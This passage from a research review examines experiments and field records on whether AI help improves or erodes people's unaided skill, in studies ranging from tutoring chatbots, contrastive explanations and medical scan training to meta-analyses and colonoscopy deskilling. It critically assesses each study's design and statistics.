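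In Othello, each type of message was related quite differently to play with the assistant and play without it:

| Share of messages | Correlation with assisted score | Correlation with unaided score |
|---|---|---|
| Thinking aloud | −0.05 | +0.36 |
| Requests for a solution | +0.38 | −0.22 |

Assisted and unaided scores had a correlation of −0.31, so people who did well with the assistant tended to do worse alone. In Connect Four, too, people who thought aloud more did better afterwards. Players who did better unaided also asked for solutions, but they more often included their own reasoning when they asked.

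A negative correlation of this kind is good evidence that an assisted score is a poor guide to what someone can do alone, but not that the assistant made anyone worse. The correlation would be negative even if the assistant taught nobody anything. People who don't understand Othello would ask for moves, copy them, score well, and then struggle without help, while people with some understanding would follow their own ideas, score lower while the assistant was available, and do better afterwards.

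The Othello study also had a group of 100 people who never used AI, and the comparison with them shows no sign of harm on average. On the unaided boards, people who had used the assistant finished with 0.25 more discs out of 64 than the no-AI group (95% interval −0.58 to +1.09). Those who thought aloud in at least 40% of their messages finished with 1.78 more than the no-AI group. The researchers interpret this as a gain among the people who reasoned most, but it compares a self-selected part of one group with the whole of another. Some people in the no-AI group would also have thought aloud if they'd had someone to talk to, and they may have been its best players.

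The researchers tried to rule out prior skill as an explanation. Before the assistant appeared, they recorded whether each player's first move was correct, along with the player's confidence and self-rated skill. Adjusting for these measures left the result for thinking aloud almost unchanged. But one move is a weak measure of ability, and the researchers had excluded people who seemed skilled, so the remaining players varied less in skill. The measures barely predicted unaided scores even in the no-AI group, so adjusting for them is unlikely to have removed much bias. The researchers acknowledge this, and add that thinking aloud may just be a sign of paying attention to the board.

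When the researchers rewrote players' messages as direct requests for a move, leaving the board and earlier conversation unchanged, the assistant gave direct answers more often. So the way people ask affects the help they get. Testing whether it also affects what they learn would need an experiment that changes how people ask.

An experiment can give everyone the same assistant and randomly tell half of them to explain their thinking before each request. Similarly, Maier and colleagues gave some participants feedback on their reliance, and those participants did better on the unaided test. *HelpCoach* (2026) describes a tool that guides how people ask for help. Knowledge retention rose by 1.9 points with the tool and by 0.3 without it (p = 0.006).

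Such experiments need many people, because some will ignore the instruction and others would have explained their thinking anyway. If thinking aloud raises later scores by half a standard deviation, and the instruction raises the share of people who do it from 30% to 60%, the groups will differ by only 0.15 standard deviations. Detecting that difference would take about 700 people in each group, by the formula used earlier.

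## Which forms of assistance leave skill behind

Researchers can randomly assign the form of help an AI gives, rather than letting people choose how they use it. Many such experiments test a version of the answer-production hypothesis, the idea that help teaches people when they must still produce the answer themselves. For example, one chatbot might tell users that an email is phishing because the sender's address doesn't belong to the bank, while another says only that banks write from their own web domain. Users of the first can copy its answer, but users of the second must apply the fact to judge the email themselves.

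If the hypothesis is right, people who used the fact-only chatbot should later do better alone than people who used the one that gave verdicts. They should also do better than people who practised without a chatbot. Otherwise, the difference between the two chatbot groups may only mean that verdicts do harm.

### Explanations with and without an answer

Gajos and Mamykina (2022), in *Do People Engage Cognitively with AI?*, tested the idea with questions about food. People saw two meals and chose the one with more carbohydrate, fat, protein or fibre. Each question depended on one fact, for example that avocados are a significant source of fat. There were eight facts and three questions about each. People answered the first question alone, got some kind of help or feedback with the second, and answered the third alone. The session typically took six minutes.

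Each person in the experiment experienced every condition, with the kind of help randomly assigned for each fact. This avoids much of the carryover problem in crossover designs, because what people learn about avocados in one condition helps them little with soy beans in another.

To measure improvement, Gajos and Mamykina used a score called normalised change:

- If accuracy rose: (later − earlier) ÷ (1 − earlier)
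- If accuracy fell: (later − earlier) ÷ earlier
- If accuracy stayed the same: 0

The score is the share of the possible improvement that someone made or, if their accuracy fell, the share of their original accuracy that they lost. Going from 50% to 75% gives 0.5, and going from 75% to 50% gives −0.33. The change from the first question to the second measures the immediate benefit of the help, and the change from the first to the third measures learning.

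People can get a positive score without learning anything, because each condition covered only two or three facts per person and, under this formula, lucky and unlucky answers don't always cancel out. For example, someone with a constant 70% chance of being right, who answers two questions before and two after, will average about +0.08. The scores therefore have to be compared with a baseline, and each experiment had two baseline conditions without AI. In one, people chose a meal and then saw "Correct" or "Not quite". In the other, they also saw a short explanation.

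| AI help | Immediate benefit | Learning | Learning, "Correct" or "Not quite" only | Learning, with explanation added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendation and explanation (251 people) | 0.34 | 0.21 | 0.19 | 0.33 |
| Own answer first, then recommendation and explanation (268 people) | 0.39 | 0.12 | 0.16 | 0.35 |
| Explanation only (221 people) | 0.42 | 0.34 | 0.14 | 0.32 |

All three kinds of AI help improved people's choices at the time. Only the explanation without a recommendation taught them more than feedback of "Correct" or "Not quite" did, and a replication with roughly 300 new people gave the same result. Gajos and Mamykina took the idea of explaining without recommending from research on navigation aids. In one such study, people who saw only their position on a map found their way as well as people who also got turn arrows, and learned more about the area.

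These results fit the hypothesis, but no single experiment compared an explanation alone with an explanation plus a recommendation. The first experiment used mostly unpaid volunteers and the third mostly paid online workers, though that difference probably doesn't matter, since the replication used only volunteers. The screen layout is a more serious concern. Green arrows pointed to the explanation when it appeared alone, but to the recommended meal in the other two designs. People may have learned more from the explanation alone because the arrows drew their attention to it.

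The middle row of the table fits the hypothesis less well. These people gave an answer before they saw the AI's, but they learned no more than the baseline group. People in the baseline with explanations learned far more (0.35 against 0.12), although they went through nearly the same steps. They chose a meal, found out which choice was right, and read why. With only two meals to choose from, "Not quite" revealed the right answer as clearly as a recommendation would have.

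So producing an answer first was not enough, and people could learn from an explanation they saw only after choosing. Gajos and Mamykina suggest that people may read feedback on their own performance more carefully than optional AI advice, or take an expert's explanation more seriously. Having to produce the answer may be just one way to get people to read the explanation.

The design may also work better for some people than others. With the explanation alone, people who enjoy effortful thinking scored 0.39 for learning and the rest 0.26. The simulated AI was always right, and the last question came within minutes, so the experiments don't show how well the design works with an AI that makes mistakes or whether the learning lasts.

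### Explaining the mistake someone is likely to make

An explanation may also teach more if it addresses the reader's mistake. Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues (2025), in *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills*, asked people to choose the best of seven kinds of exercise for a fictional person. One character, Natalie, is 62, rarely exercises, and wants to build muscle and become more flexible. From an ordinary explanation, the reader learns why pilates suits her. From a contrastive explanation, the reader learns that many people would choose resistance training, which may build more muscle, but that pilates does more for flexibility.

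To write such explanations, the researchers first trained a simple model on the choices of people working alone to predict the likely mistake. The language model GPT-4 then described the difference between the two choices.

The analysis covers 628 people. They did five tasks alone, 14 with or without help, and five more alone. Final scores, adjusted for the first five tasks, were:

| Help during the 14 tasks | Correct on the final unaided tasks |
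|---|---|
| None | 32% |
| AI's choice with an ordinary explanation | 39% |
| AI's choice contrasted with a random alternative | 41% |
| Own choice first, then AI's choice contrasted with it | 43% |
| AI's choice contrasted with a likely human choice | 47% |

Explanations that contrasted the AI's choice with the likely human one beat ordinary explanations by 8 percentage points (d = 0.35, 95% interval 0.11 to 0.60). Both groups saw the AI's choice before making their own, so neither had to produce the answer, but the content of their explanations differed. People who had to choose first learned no more than those who saw the contrast straight away (43% against 47%, not a significant difference).

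The contrastive explanations worked even though the AI was wrong on four of the 14 tasks. On those four, it gave reasons for choosing a plausible but worse exercise, and 14% of people with AI help chose correctly, compared with 29% of people without it.

The comparison with the no-AI group is less reliable. The researchers recruited 800 people, and the degrees of freedom in their tests imply that they analysed 87 people in the no-AI group and between 125 and 146 in each of the other groups. If the groups started out equal in size, exclusions removed almost half of the no-AI group but at most 22% of any other. One exclusion rule, for near-random accuracy, applied only to people with AI help, which could make the AI groups look better. The no-AI group also stayed at around 30%, as would be expected if its members weren't told which choices were right.

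As in other experiments, people couldn't tell how much they had learned. How competent they felt had no correlation with their actual improvement.

### Two chatbots in a mathematics class

*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) reports the largest of these experiments, the trial with nearly 1,000 school pupils mentioned at the start. Compared with having no AI, a plain chatbot raised pupils' practice scores by 48% but lowered their scores on the unaided exam by 17%. A guided tutor raised practice scores by 127% and left exam scores about the same.

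*Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, an earlier version of the paper by Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, describes a trial in about fifty classes at a Turkish high school, with four 90-minute sessions each in the autumn of 2023. In each session, a teacher reviewed a topic, pupils practised, and then they took a closed-book exam. Each exam problem closely resembled a practice problem. During practice, some classes had only their textbooks and notes, some also had a plain chat window running on GPT-4, and some had the guided tutor. The tutor used the same model, but its prompt contained the correct solution, common mistakes, and instructions to give hints without revealing the answer.

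The percentages above are relative to the scores of the classes without AI, which were low. In points out of 100, the results were:

| | Practice | Unaided exam |
|---|---|---|
| Books and notes | 28.4 | 32.1 |
| Plain chatbot | 42.1 | 26.7 |
| Guided tutor | 64.5 | 31.7 |

The loss with the plain chatbot was therefore 5.4 points (95% interval about 1 to 10), or 0.19 standard deviations, close to the loss in Liu and colleagues' larger fractions experiment.

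For the guided tutor, the interval runs from about 3 points below the classes without AI to about 2 points above them, which rules out a large effect in either direction. Pupils with the tutor scored more than twice as high during practice as pupils with books, but did no better than them when working alone minutes later. They still rated their exam performance significantly higher than pupils without AI did. Users of the plain chatbot didn't notice that they had done worse.

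The tutor withheld answers, but it also had the correct solutions and the teachers' notes, so either difference could explain its better result. When asked for the answer to a practice problem, the plain chatbot was right only 51% of the time, and its users may have learned less because its errors misled them.

Bastani and colleagues tested whether the chatbot's mistakes caused the loss by comparing exam problems whose practice versions it usually got right with those it usually got wrong. If mistakes were the cause, the loss should have been concentrated in the problems it usually got wrong. They found only weak signs of this and concluded that pupils had mainly used the chatbot as a "crutch".

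The chatbot's mistakes may explain more of the harm than that suggests. In their model, a chatbot that made no mistakes would still lower exam scores by 3.5 points, but the 95% interval runs from a loss of about 9 points to a gain of about 2. The chatbot's actual error rates add another 2 points to the loss. So mistakes could account for over a third of the harm, and the trial doesn't show that correct answers alone did any. This matters because a current model would make far fewer mistakes on school mathematics.

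The chess experiment from the previous section separates the two more cleanly, because the groups differed only in whether players could ask for the best move. INSEAD Knowledge's *How On-Demand AI Assistance Undermines Learning* calls the gap between them a remarkably large effect for such a subtle difference in design. The experiment is good evidence that access to answers holds people back, but not for the other half of the hypothesis, that help without answers teaches.

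### Asking questions and making people wait

A Socratic tutor asks questions that lead a person to the answer. *Turning Errors into Successes* (2026) reports an experiment that compared a Socratic tutor with two kinds of explanation. The experiment was preregistered, meaning the researchers published their predictions and planned tests in advance. When people made a mistake, the Socratic tutor asked follow-up questions to help them correct it, and they corrected 131 of 206 mistakes this way.

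People who had the Socratic tutor later scored 9 percentage points higher (0.24 standard deviations) on new questions about the points they had practised. The researchers had expected no benefit, so they weren't looking for this result. But it only just reached significance (p = 0.048), and the 95% interval runs from nearly zero to about 18 points. The advantage did not extend to points that people hadn't practised or to a harder challenge question. Tailoring the explanations to each person's mistake made no significant difference, unlike in the exercise experiment.

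A simpler approach is to make people try before they get help. In *Hint-Writing with Deferred AI Assistance* (2026), data science students wrote hints for faulty solutions to programming problems. On a later test, students who had AI help at once scored 4.75 out of 10, those who got it only later scored 5.67, and those who never had it scored 5.70. As in the school, immediate help looks harmful and delayed help looks no better than none.

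The evidence for harm is thin, though. Only 62 of the 97 students who took the pretest also took the later test. The students with immediate help had scored lower on the pretest, so the researchers picked 20 whose scores resembled those of the other groups. If the other groups were about the same size and their scores varied as much, the 95% interval for the gap between immediate help and none would just include zero.

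Other experiments give little reason to think that answering first helps. It made no difference in the food experiment or the exercise experiment. In Trattner's study of health claims, people didn't learn more when they saw the evidence before the verdict, and if anything they did slightly worse eight days later. People who answer first can still accept or reject the AI's answer without working out why it differs from their own.

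Less controlled evidence is inconclusive. *LLM Pedagogical Behavior in AI Tutoring Interactions* (2026) relates students' scores on three unaided exams to how much of the work an ordinary AI assistant had left to them. After accounting for students' earlier achievement and their behaviour in the chats, this measure explained only another 1 to 2 percentage points of the variation in exam scores. But the assistant nearly always gave substantial help, so few students received mostly hints, and the study could easily have missed a real benefit of hints.

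### Telling people what they are handing over

Designers can try to change how people use the AI instead of restricting it. In the fractions experiment with 704 people, Maier and colleagues tested two ways of doing this, both meant to reduce "answer offloading", or asking the assistant for the complete answer.

One was metacognitive feedback, meaning feedback about people's own thinking. After each problem, a short message described how the person had used the assistant and what that meant for their practice, and suggested something to notice next time. It didn't tell them to ask for less help. The other was a reward in points with no cash value. A correct answer earned 10 points if the person had worked alone or asked only for guidance, 5 if they had asked for an intermediate result, and 1 if they had asked for the complete answer.

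People were randomly assigned to feedback, the reward, both, neither, or no AI at all. Everyone saw the correct solution after each practice problem, and the test used new numbers.

| Group | Practice problems with a complete answer requested | Unaided test |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | n/a | 65% |
| AI only | 18% | 62% |
| AI with feedback | 13% | 67% |
| AI with reward | 15% | 58% |
| AI with both | 10% | 64% |

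The researchers had preregistered predictions of both benefits of feedback mentioned earlier, fewer requests for complete answers and better test results. Feedback roughly halved the odds of requesting a complete answer. Its effect on test results is less certain. The odds ratio for solving a problem has a 95% interval from 0.98 to 2.33, and the p-value of 0.03 is one-sided. The two-sided value would be about 0.06, so the evidence for this effect is encouraging but not strong.

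The improvement also seems larger than the drop in answer requests can explain. Feedback reduced requests for complete answers from about 16.5% of problems to 11.5%, or less than half a problem per person. Among people with AI, every 10-point increase in that percentage was associated with 32% lower odds of solving a test problem. Even if requesting answers caused that whole difference, cutting requests by 5 points would multiply the odds by only about 1.2. The feedback may also have made people concentrate harder, or some of the improvement may be due to chance.

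The reward cut the odds of asking for any help on a problem by about 60%, but people who were offered it did no better on the test. Getting people to use the AI less therefore isn't necessarily enough. Maier and colleagues think the reward also discouraged people from asking for useful guidance, while the feedback helped them judge what to ask for. Feedback seemed to interrupt the habit of asking for complete answers. After asking for one, people asked for the next one 70% of the time without feedback and 56% with it.

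Here too, the better design only brought test scores back to about the level of the group with no AI, which scored 65%. The two groups with feedback averaged 65.5%.

### Teaching students how to ask

*Beyond Access* (Amanlou, Amou-Jafari and colleagues, 2026) tested training in how to learn from a language model during a four-week statistics course at the University of Tehran. One group practised without AI, one could use a language model freely, and one used the same model after the training. The training covered asking for reasoning rather than answers, taking hints one step at a time, and checking the model's output. Students took every quiz and the final exam unaided, with the exam two weeks after the last quiz.

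| Group | Last quiz | Final exam |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 50% | 56% |
| Unrestricted AI | 57% | 56% |
| Guided AI | 73% | 70% |

These are the largest differences in favour of guided help in any experiment in this section, and the delayed exam is a strength. But the groups in the table have only 12 or 13 students each. On the final exam, the 14-point advantage of guided over unrestricted AI has a 95% interval from −1 to +29, and the interval for the advantage over no AI is −3 to +31.

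The researchers also divided students into groups by hand, to balance their first-week scores, rather than at random. After reading the chat records, they moved two students who had free access but asked for help in the recommended way into the guided group, and two who had ignored their training into the unrestricted group. The table shows the groups after these moves.

With groups this small, moving four people can change the results a lot. Suppose the training had no effect, but the students who moved into the guided group score 80% and those who moved out score 50%. In groups of 12, the exchange raises one average by 5 points and lowers the other by 5, creating a 10-point gap. Amanlou and colleagues say that the results are associations. The finding that training changed behaviour is more dependable. In the original groups, trained students followed an average of 3.2 of the six rules,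 compared with 2.4 for students with free access.

### Medical students and lung scans

The strongest evidence against the hypothesis comes from medicine. *Predictive AI Can Support Human Learning while Preserving Error Diversity* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports two preregistered experiments at a teaching hospital in China. Medical students with no experience of reading scans attended a one-hour lecture and a 25-minute workshop on ten cases, then judged whether growths in 30 lung scans were cancerous. Surgery or three years of follow-up had established the right answers.

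The AI in these experiments outlined the growth on each scan, listed features such as its size and density, and estimated the probability of cancer. Students could get 25 of the 30 scans right just by treating any estimate over 50% as cancer.

The second experiment, with 240 students, included the better test of learning, because everyone judged the last 15 scans without AI:

| Earlier AI help | Correct on the last 15 scans |
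|---|---|
| None | 78% |
| Outlines and probabilities during the workshop | 82% |
| Full AI output on the first 15 scans | 88% |

Students who had used the AI on the first 15 scans were 10 percentage points more accurate than those who had worked alone throughout (95% interval 6 to 14). They caught more cancers and raised fewer false alarms, so they hadn't just become more or less cautious. Help during the workshop also raised later accuracy, by 4 points. No group had both kinds of help and then worked alone, so the experiment doesn't show whether the two benefits add up.

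The workshop's results were more mixed in the first experiment, which had 336 students. Among students who then judged all 30 scans alone, those whose workshop had included AI were right 71% of the time, compared with 68% for the others, but they also missed slightly more cancers. Part of their gain in accuracy may have come from calling fewer growths cancerous, which would not clearly make them better doctors.

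He and colleagues argue that the students learned because they had to process the AI's output to reach a diagnosis and couldn't just paste it in. The first experiment offers some support for this, since students who had AI only while judging scans didn't always copy its prediction. They went against it 23% of the time when it was right and 67% of the time when it was wrong.

But this defence stretches the hypothesis a long way. A student who sees "90% malignant" doesn't need to produce the answer the way someone given only a fact about avocados does. If help that gives away the answer still counts as leaving it to the person whenever the person happens to think, the hypothesis reduces to the claim that people learn when they think, and no result could contradict it.

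As in most of these experiments, the final scans came in the same session as the first 15. Students who had help with the first 15 may also have been less tired by the end, though tiredness alone probably doesn't explain a 10-point gap.

### Why giving the answer sometimes teaches

One possible explanation for the exceptions is feedback. Practising alone is worth much less when people never find out whether they were right, and an AI that gives mostly correct answers fills that gap. The experiments differ greatly in what people without AI got to know:

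| Task | What people without AI found out | What AI users got | AI users' later unaided result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions (Liu and colleagues' larger experiment) | The solution, after a wrong answer | Any answer on request | 6 points lower |
| Fractions (Maier and colleagues) | The solution to every problem | Guidance, or the answer on request | 3 points lower, not significant |
| Meals (Gajos and Mamykina) | The right answer and the reason | Recommendation and reason | Normalised change 0.12 lower |
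| Exercise (Buçinca and colleagues) | Apparently nothing | AI's choice, contrasted with a likely mistake | 15 points higher |
| Lung scans (He and colleagues) | Apparently nothing | Outline, features and probability | 10 points higher |

In these five comparisons, AI that gave answers beat practising alone only where the people practising alone got no answers. The cover-letter experiments fit this pattern too, since the people who practised alone had no good letter to compare with their own. On this view, the medical students learned from the AI much as they would have from an answer key that was wrong on five scans out of 30. If the students who practised alone had received the real diagnoses, the AI's advantage might have disappeared or reversed.

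A similar point may apply to work. *When AI Builds Skill, and When It Erodes It* (Tsipursky, 2026) suggests that people who revise an AI's suggestion and then see how a customer reacts get useful feedback, while a pupil who copies a complete solution may skip the practice. Tsipursky notes that this remains a hypothesis because the studies behind it didn't randomise feedback.

Another explanation is that beginners need information more than practice. The medical students had never read a scan, and people choosing exercises were right only about 30% of the time. In the fractions experiments, most people already knew the method and mainly needed to use it. This may explain some of the difference, but it can't explain all of it, because the developers in Shen and Tamkin's experiment had never seen the programming library, and those with AI still learned less. Unlike the medical students, though,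 the developers without AI got feedback, because their programs failed when they made a mistake.

Whether people learn from looking at an answer probably also depends on what it shows. A good cover letter has the qualities that the next letter needs, and an outlined growth with a probability beside it shows what a dangerous growth looks like. The answer "7/12" doesn't show how to add fractions, so people can learn that only by working the answer out.

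The same reasoning could explain why written help sometimes teaches without any back-and-forth. *ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help* (Pardos and Bhandari, 2024) randomly assigned 274 people to work on mathematics problems with help written by ChatGPT, help written by human tutors, or no help. Only the ChatGPT group learned significantly more than the group without help, although learning gains didn't differ significantly between the two groups that received help.

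Withholding the answer does not always help people learn. In Kumar and colleagues' word puzzles, people given guidance that withheld the answer did worse on new puzzles than people given no help. Working out the answer can't teach much if the hints are hard to use or the next problem needs a different insight.

The hypothesis therefore seems most useful for tasks like fractions and chess, where seeing one answer teaches people little about how to find the next and they have other ways to learn whether they were right. Even for these tasks, there is better evidence that giving answers harms learning than that withholding them improves it. People who used the guided tutor in the school or received feedback in the fractions experiment did about as well afterwards as those who had practised without AI, and neither group did clearly better.

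## What pooled trials and field records add

Many of the experiments so far were too small to detect a modest effect, and many lasted less than an hour. Researchers can partly make up for small samples by pooling trials in a meta-analysis. To study longer periods, they can use the records that schools, universities and hospitals already keep.

A meta-analysis converts each trial's result into a common unit, usually standard deviations, and averages the results, giving more weight to more precise ones. The average makes sense only if the trials measured roughly the same thing. If some trials tested everyone without AI and others let the AI group use it during the test, the average mixes what people learned with what the AI can do.

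### When the final test allows AI

*A meta-analysis of the effect of generative AI on productivity and learning* (Maier, Gunzenhäuser and colleagues, 2026) pooled 11 effects from ten studies of people learning to program, with 1,069 participants. Each study compared the exam results of students who had learned with generative AI and students who had learned without it. The average effect was g = 0.14, with a 95% interval from −0.18 to 0.47, which looks like a small and uncertain benefit.

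In three of the ten studies, however, the AI group could also use AI in the exam. Those studies compare one group's assisted performance with the other group's unaided performance. Separating them changes the picture:

| Exam | Effects | Average g | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody had AI | 8 | −0.06 | −0.36 to 0.24 |
| AI group could use AI | 3 | 0.76 | 0.24 to 1.28 |
| All studies | 11 | 0.14 | −0.18 to 0.47 |

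A simple average of the 11 effects, (8 × −0.06 + 3 × 0.76) ÷ 11, is 0.16, close to the published figure. The three studies that allowed AI in the exam therefore account for the whole apparent benefit. If the search had found six such studies instead of three, the simple average would have been 0.29, with no increase in learning.

The difference between the two kinds of exam is statistically significant (p = 0.007), but its size is less reliable because the researchers rated all three studies that allowed AI as having a high or critical risk of bias. Their conclusion that the benefits of AI don't transfer to settings without it goes a little too far. The two averages come from different students in different studies, so the comparison can't show what happened to any group of students when they lost the AI.

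Learning with AI may still affect unaided exam results, even though the average effect is estimated at only −0.06. The interval runs from an average loss of a third of a standard deviation to an average gain of a quarter. Results also varied a lot between studies, and the type of exam explained only about 45% of that variation. If the remaining variation is the same for both types of exam, the true effects on unaided exams would have a standard deviation of about 0.37. About one course in six would then have an effect above +0.31, and another one in six an effect below −0.43.

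### Fourteen trials with unaided tests

Contractor and Reyes avoided this problem when they compared their own experiment with earlier ones in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*. They included only randomized trials with at least 50 students, a group without AI, an unaided test and enough detail to calculate an effect in standard deviations and its margin of error. Fourteen studies qualified, with 24 estimates between −0.19 and 0.86 standard deviations. The average was 0.19 in favour of AI (95% interval 0.08 to 0.29).

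Contractor and Reyes had to use some judgement to put the results on one scale. For the school mathematics trial, they divided the difference in exam scores by the standard deviation among pupils without AI. For a programming experiment in Munich, they divided the difference in improvement by the standard deviation of pretest scores. If most people know very little at the start, their pretest scores are close together, and dividing by the small standard deviation makes a given improvement look larger. The report on the Esperanto experiment didn't give the standard deviation of its exam scores, so Contractor and Reyes inferred it from other statistics.

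They also combined all the estimates from each study before averaging across studies, so that each study counted once. This is standard practice, but it hides differences between forms of help. In the school mathematics trial, the effect was −0.19 for the plain chatbot, the largest loss in the survey, and −0.01 for the guided tutor. The tutor's estimate was more precise, so weighting by precision gives a combined effect of about −0.05. The largest gain, among engineering students who reviewed course material with an AI and a structured set of prompts, also shrinks, because it is combined with the gain of 0.09 among students in the same experiment who had the AI without the prompts.

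The average also depends on who was eligible. Contractor and Reyes left out working professionals and general online participants to compare their results with those of other students. That excludes both the losses in the fractions and programming-library experiments and the gains in the cover-letter experiments.

Small trials may also have raised the average. All six estimates of 0.40 or more came from samples of fewer than 200 students, and no estimate from a sample that small was below −0.07. Chance should make some small trials' estimates too high and others too low, so this lopsided pattern may mean that some small trials with disappointing results were never published. Small trials may also have given students more intensive help.

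Two of the larger trials still found gains. In Sierra Leone, the LearnLM Team randomly assigned 48 mathematics classes to use Google's Gemini in a guided-learning mode for half of their weekly lessons or to continue as usual. Among the 1,423 pupils analysed after eight weeks, those in the Gemini classes scored 0.26 standard deviations higher on an unaided test. In Nigeria, a trial with 759 pupils used a chatbot in teacher-guided English classes after school. Pupils in these classes scored 0.24 standard deviations higher on an English test and 0.21 higher on a regular school exam. Some of that gain may have come from the additional teaching, unless the comparison group also had extra classes.

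These results don't contradict the programming meta-analysis. The intervals around the two averages overlap, and only three of the 14 trials were about programming. One of those three is also in the programming meta-analysis, so the two averages aren't fully independent.

In November 2026, Stanford's AI Hub for Education published *The Evidence Base on AI in K-12*, which covers 52 studies of the causal effects of generative AI in school education, up from 20 in its March review. The 52 include quasi-experiments (comparisons without random assignment) and studies of tools for teachers, so not all of them test what pupils can do alone. Five of the added studies tested tools for pupils in American schools, whereas the March review had no such studies. The reviewers warn against generalizing the findings broadly across American schools.

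### Colonoscopies on days without AI

Records from real workplaces can show what happens to people who already have a skill. The best-known example is the Polish study from the opening section, *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, in which Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) examined how endoscopists who regularly used an AI detection system performed without it.

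*Is AI ruining our skills?* (Lenharo, 2026) reports that the doctors had each done at least 2,000 colonoscopies. After the AI system arrived, they had it on some days but not others, so the researchers could compare their unaided performance before and after. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI and clinical reasoning, 19 doctors at four centres found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 colonoscopies (28.4%) in the three months before the system arrived. In the three months after, they found one in 145 of the 648 they did without AI (22.4%). The 95% interval for the drop is 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points.

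The review lists three explanations other than deskilling: a change in the patients, the season, or some other trend over time. A change in the patients is a particular concern because the later figure comes only from procedures done without AI. If the centres tended to use AI for patients at higher risk, the remaining patients would have had fewer adenomas.

That shift would have to be large to explain the whole drop. Suppose doctors find adenomas in 40% of high-risk patients and 20% of the rest. If their skill didn't change, the share of high-risk patients would have to fall from 42% to 12% to produce the observed rates. The association also remained after Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for other factors. The raw figures imply that the odds of finding an adenoma were 0.73 times as high after the system arrived, compared with 0.69 after adjustment. However, adjustment can't account for differences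 that nobody recorded.

The interval is also probably too narrow. It matches one calculated by treating all 1,443 colonoscopies as independent, but only 19 doctors performed them. If a few of those doctors did worse than usual for a few months, that could account for much of the drop.

Even if the AI did cause the decline, the doctors may not have lost any skill. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that regular use of AI can leave doctors less motivated and less focused when they work without it. A doctor who searches less carefully without AI might recover within a week of losing the system for good, but one who has forgotten what a flat adenoma looks like would need retraining. Following the same doctors through several weeks without AI would help to separate these explanations.

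Later work has not settled the question. The review found no other study that directly tested whether using AI makes doctors perform worse when they work without it. Lenharo quotes Yuichi Mori, who co-wrote the study, as saying that more research is needed to confirm the effect. By contrast, the journal editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling* calls a different study of AI-assisted colonoscopy, by Okumura and colleagues, "a reassuring signal".

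The Polish study lacks a comparison group of doctors who never had the AI, followed over the same months. Existing records could supply one. According to *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Norway's national registry tracks the share of colonoscopies in which doctors find at least one polyp of 5 mm or more. This share is a stand-in for the adenoma rate. If the share fell only at hospitals that had introduced AI, and only in procedures done without it, a seasonal effect or a national trend would be a poor explanation for the drop.

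Older automation offers a clearer case of lost skill. Lenharo describes a 2018 study of accountants who had used an automated accounting system, without AI, for more than a decade. When they lost access to the system, they had forgotten how to do several routine tasks. Their decade of disuse was a much longer and more complete break from practice than three months of working with AI on some days.

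### Word problems and graphs before and after ChatGPT

Researchers can also look for a change in unaided performance after ChatGPT's public release in November 2022. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (Rismanchian, Uzun and colleagues, 2026) compares two kinds of mathematics problem on the learning platform ALEKS to try to separate the effect of ChatGPT from other changes in education since then, including the aftermath of the pandemic. Students can paste a word problem into a chatbot and copy back the answer. For a graph problem, they have to read a plot and move parts of it on the screen, which makes a chatbot much harder to use.

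The way students study changed more for word problems than for graph problems, as expected if AI was the cause. Over the 11 quarters after ChatGPT's release, the time college students spent learning to solve word problems fell by 27% relative to graph problems. The fall was 31% for high-school students and 9% for middle-school students, with no detectable change among ten- and eleven-year-olds. This pattern is hard to explain without AI, especially since the gap in response times on a related placement test grew only when students were unsupervised.

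To see whether students also knew less, the researchers turned to the placement test, which over 400 American colleges use to decide which mathematics course a student should start with. Students usually take it once, practise on the platform, and take it again. The analysis used 6,698 answers from supervised sessions, all to questions that the software had chosen at random rather than to suit the student. The model was

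log-odds of a correct answer = question + quarter + β × W × T

"Question" stands for how easy a question is, and "quarter" for anything that affected all questions in the same three months. W is 1 for a word problem and 0 for a graph problem, and T is the number of quarters since ChatGPT's release. The estimate of β was −0.026, which adds up to −0.286 over 11 quarters. That multiplies the odds of a correct answer by e^(−0.286), or 0.75 (95% interval 0.56 to 0.98).

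A 25% fall in the odds means a smaller percentage fall in the share of problems solved. If students would otherwise have solved 60% of the word problems, their odds would fall from 1.5 to about 1.13, and they would solve 53%. The fall is also relative to graph problems, so it would not show any harm or benefit that affected both kinds equally.

By the same calculation, the odds rose by 85% in unsupervised sessions. Rismanchian and colleagues argue that only AI could explain why word problems got harder for supervised students and easier for unsupervised ones. But the two changes could have separate causes. The rise in unsupervised sessions is probably due to students using AI during the test, but it offers little evidence about why supervised students did worse.

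Weaker reading is one possible cause. Students who reached college in 2024 or 2025 had spent part of their school years in the pandemic. If they read less well than earlier students, they would struggle more with word problems than with graphs, whether or not they had studied with AI. Unsupervised students could have had the same difficulty and hidden it by asking a chatbot. The two kinds of problem followed similar trends before ChatGPT, but the data on correct answers begin only in mid-2020. The effect of weaker reading could also have grown as younger students arrived.

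The researchers acknowledge that they never observed who used AI, and that the data on study time and on test answers come from different groups of students. They therefore can't show that the students who rushed through practice were the ones who later got word problems wrong. Four of the five authors work for the company that owns the platform.

### Pupils who use AI and pupils who don't

Strömberg, Lei and Wu (2026) did have data on individual use. According to *Using AI could reduce exam scores by a fifth* (Zhang, 2026), they followed more than 26,000 middle- and high-school pupils in a county in central China for 30 months. About 80% of the pupils said they used generative AI, and the researchers compared them with the rest, tracking homework, monthly tests and entrance exams. Pupils decided for themselves whether to use AI.

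Students who used AI scored 18% higher on homework, and their homework time fell from 64 to 45 minutes. Within six months, though, their monthly exam scores had dropped by 20%. After two years, they scored 24% lower on the high school entrance exam and 18% lower on the university entrance exam.

These percentages are easy to misread beside the 17% loss in the school mathematics trial, because similar percentages can mean very different numbers of points. The 17% loss was only 5.4 points out of 100, while a 20% drop for a pupil who would otherwise score 70 is 14 points.

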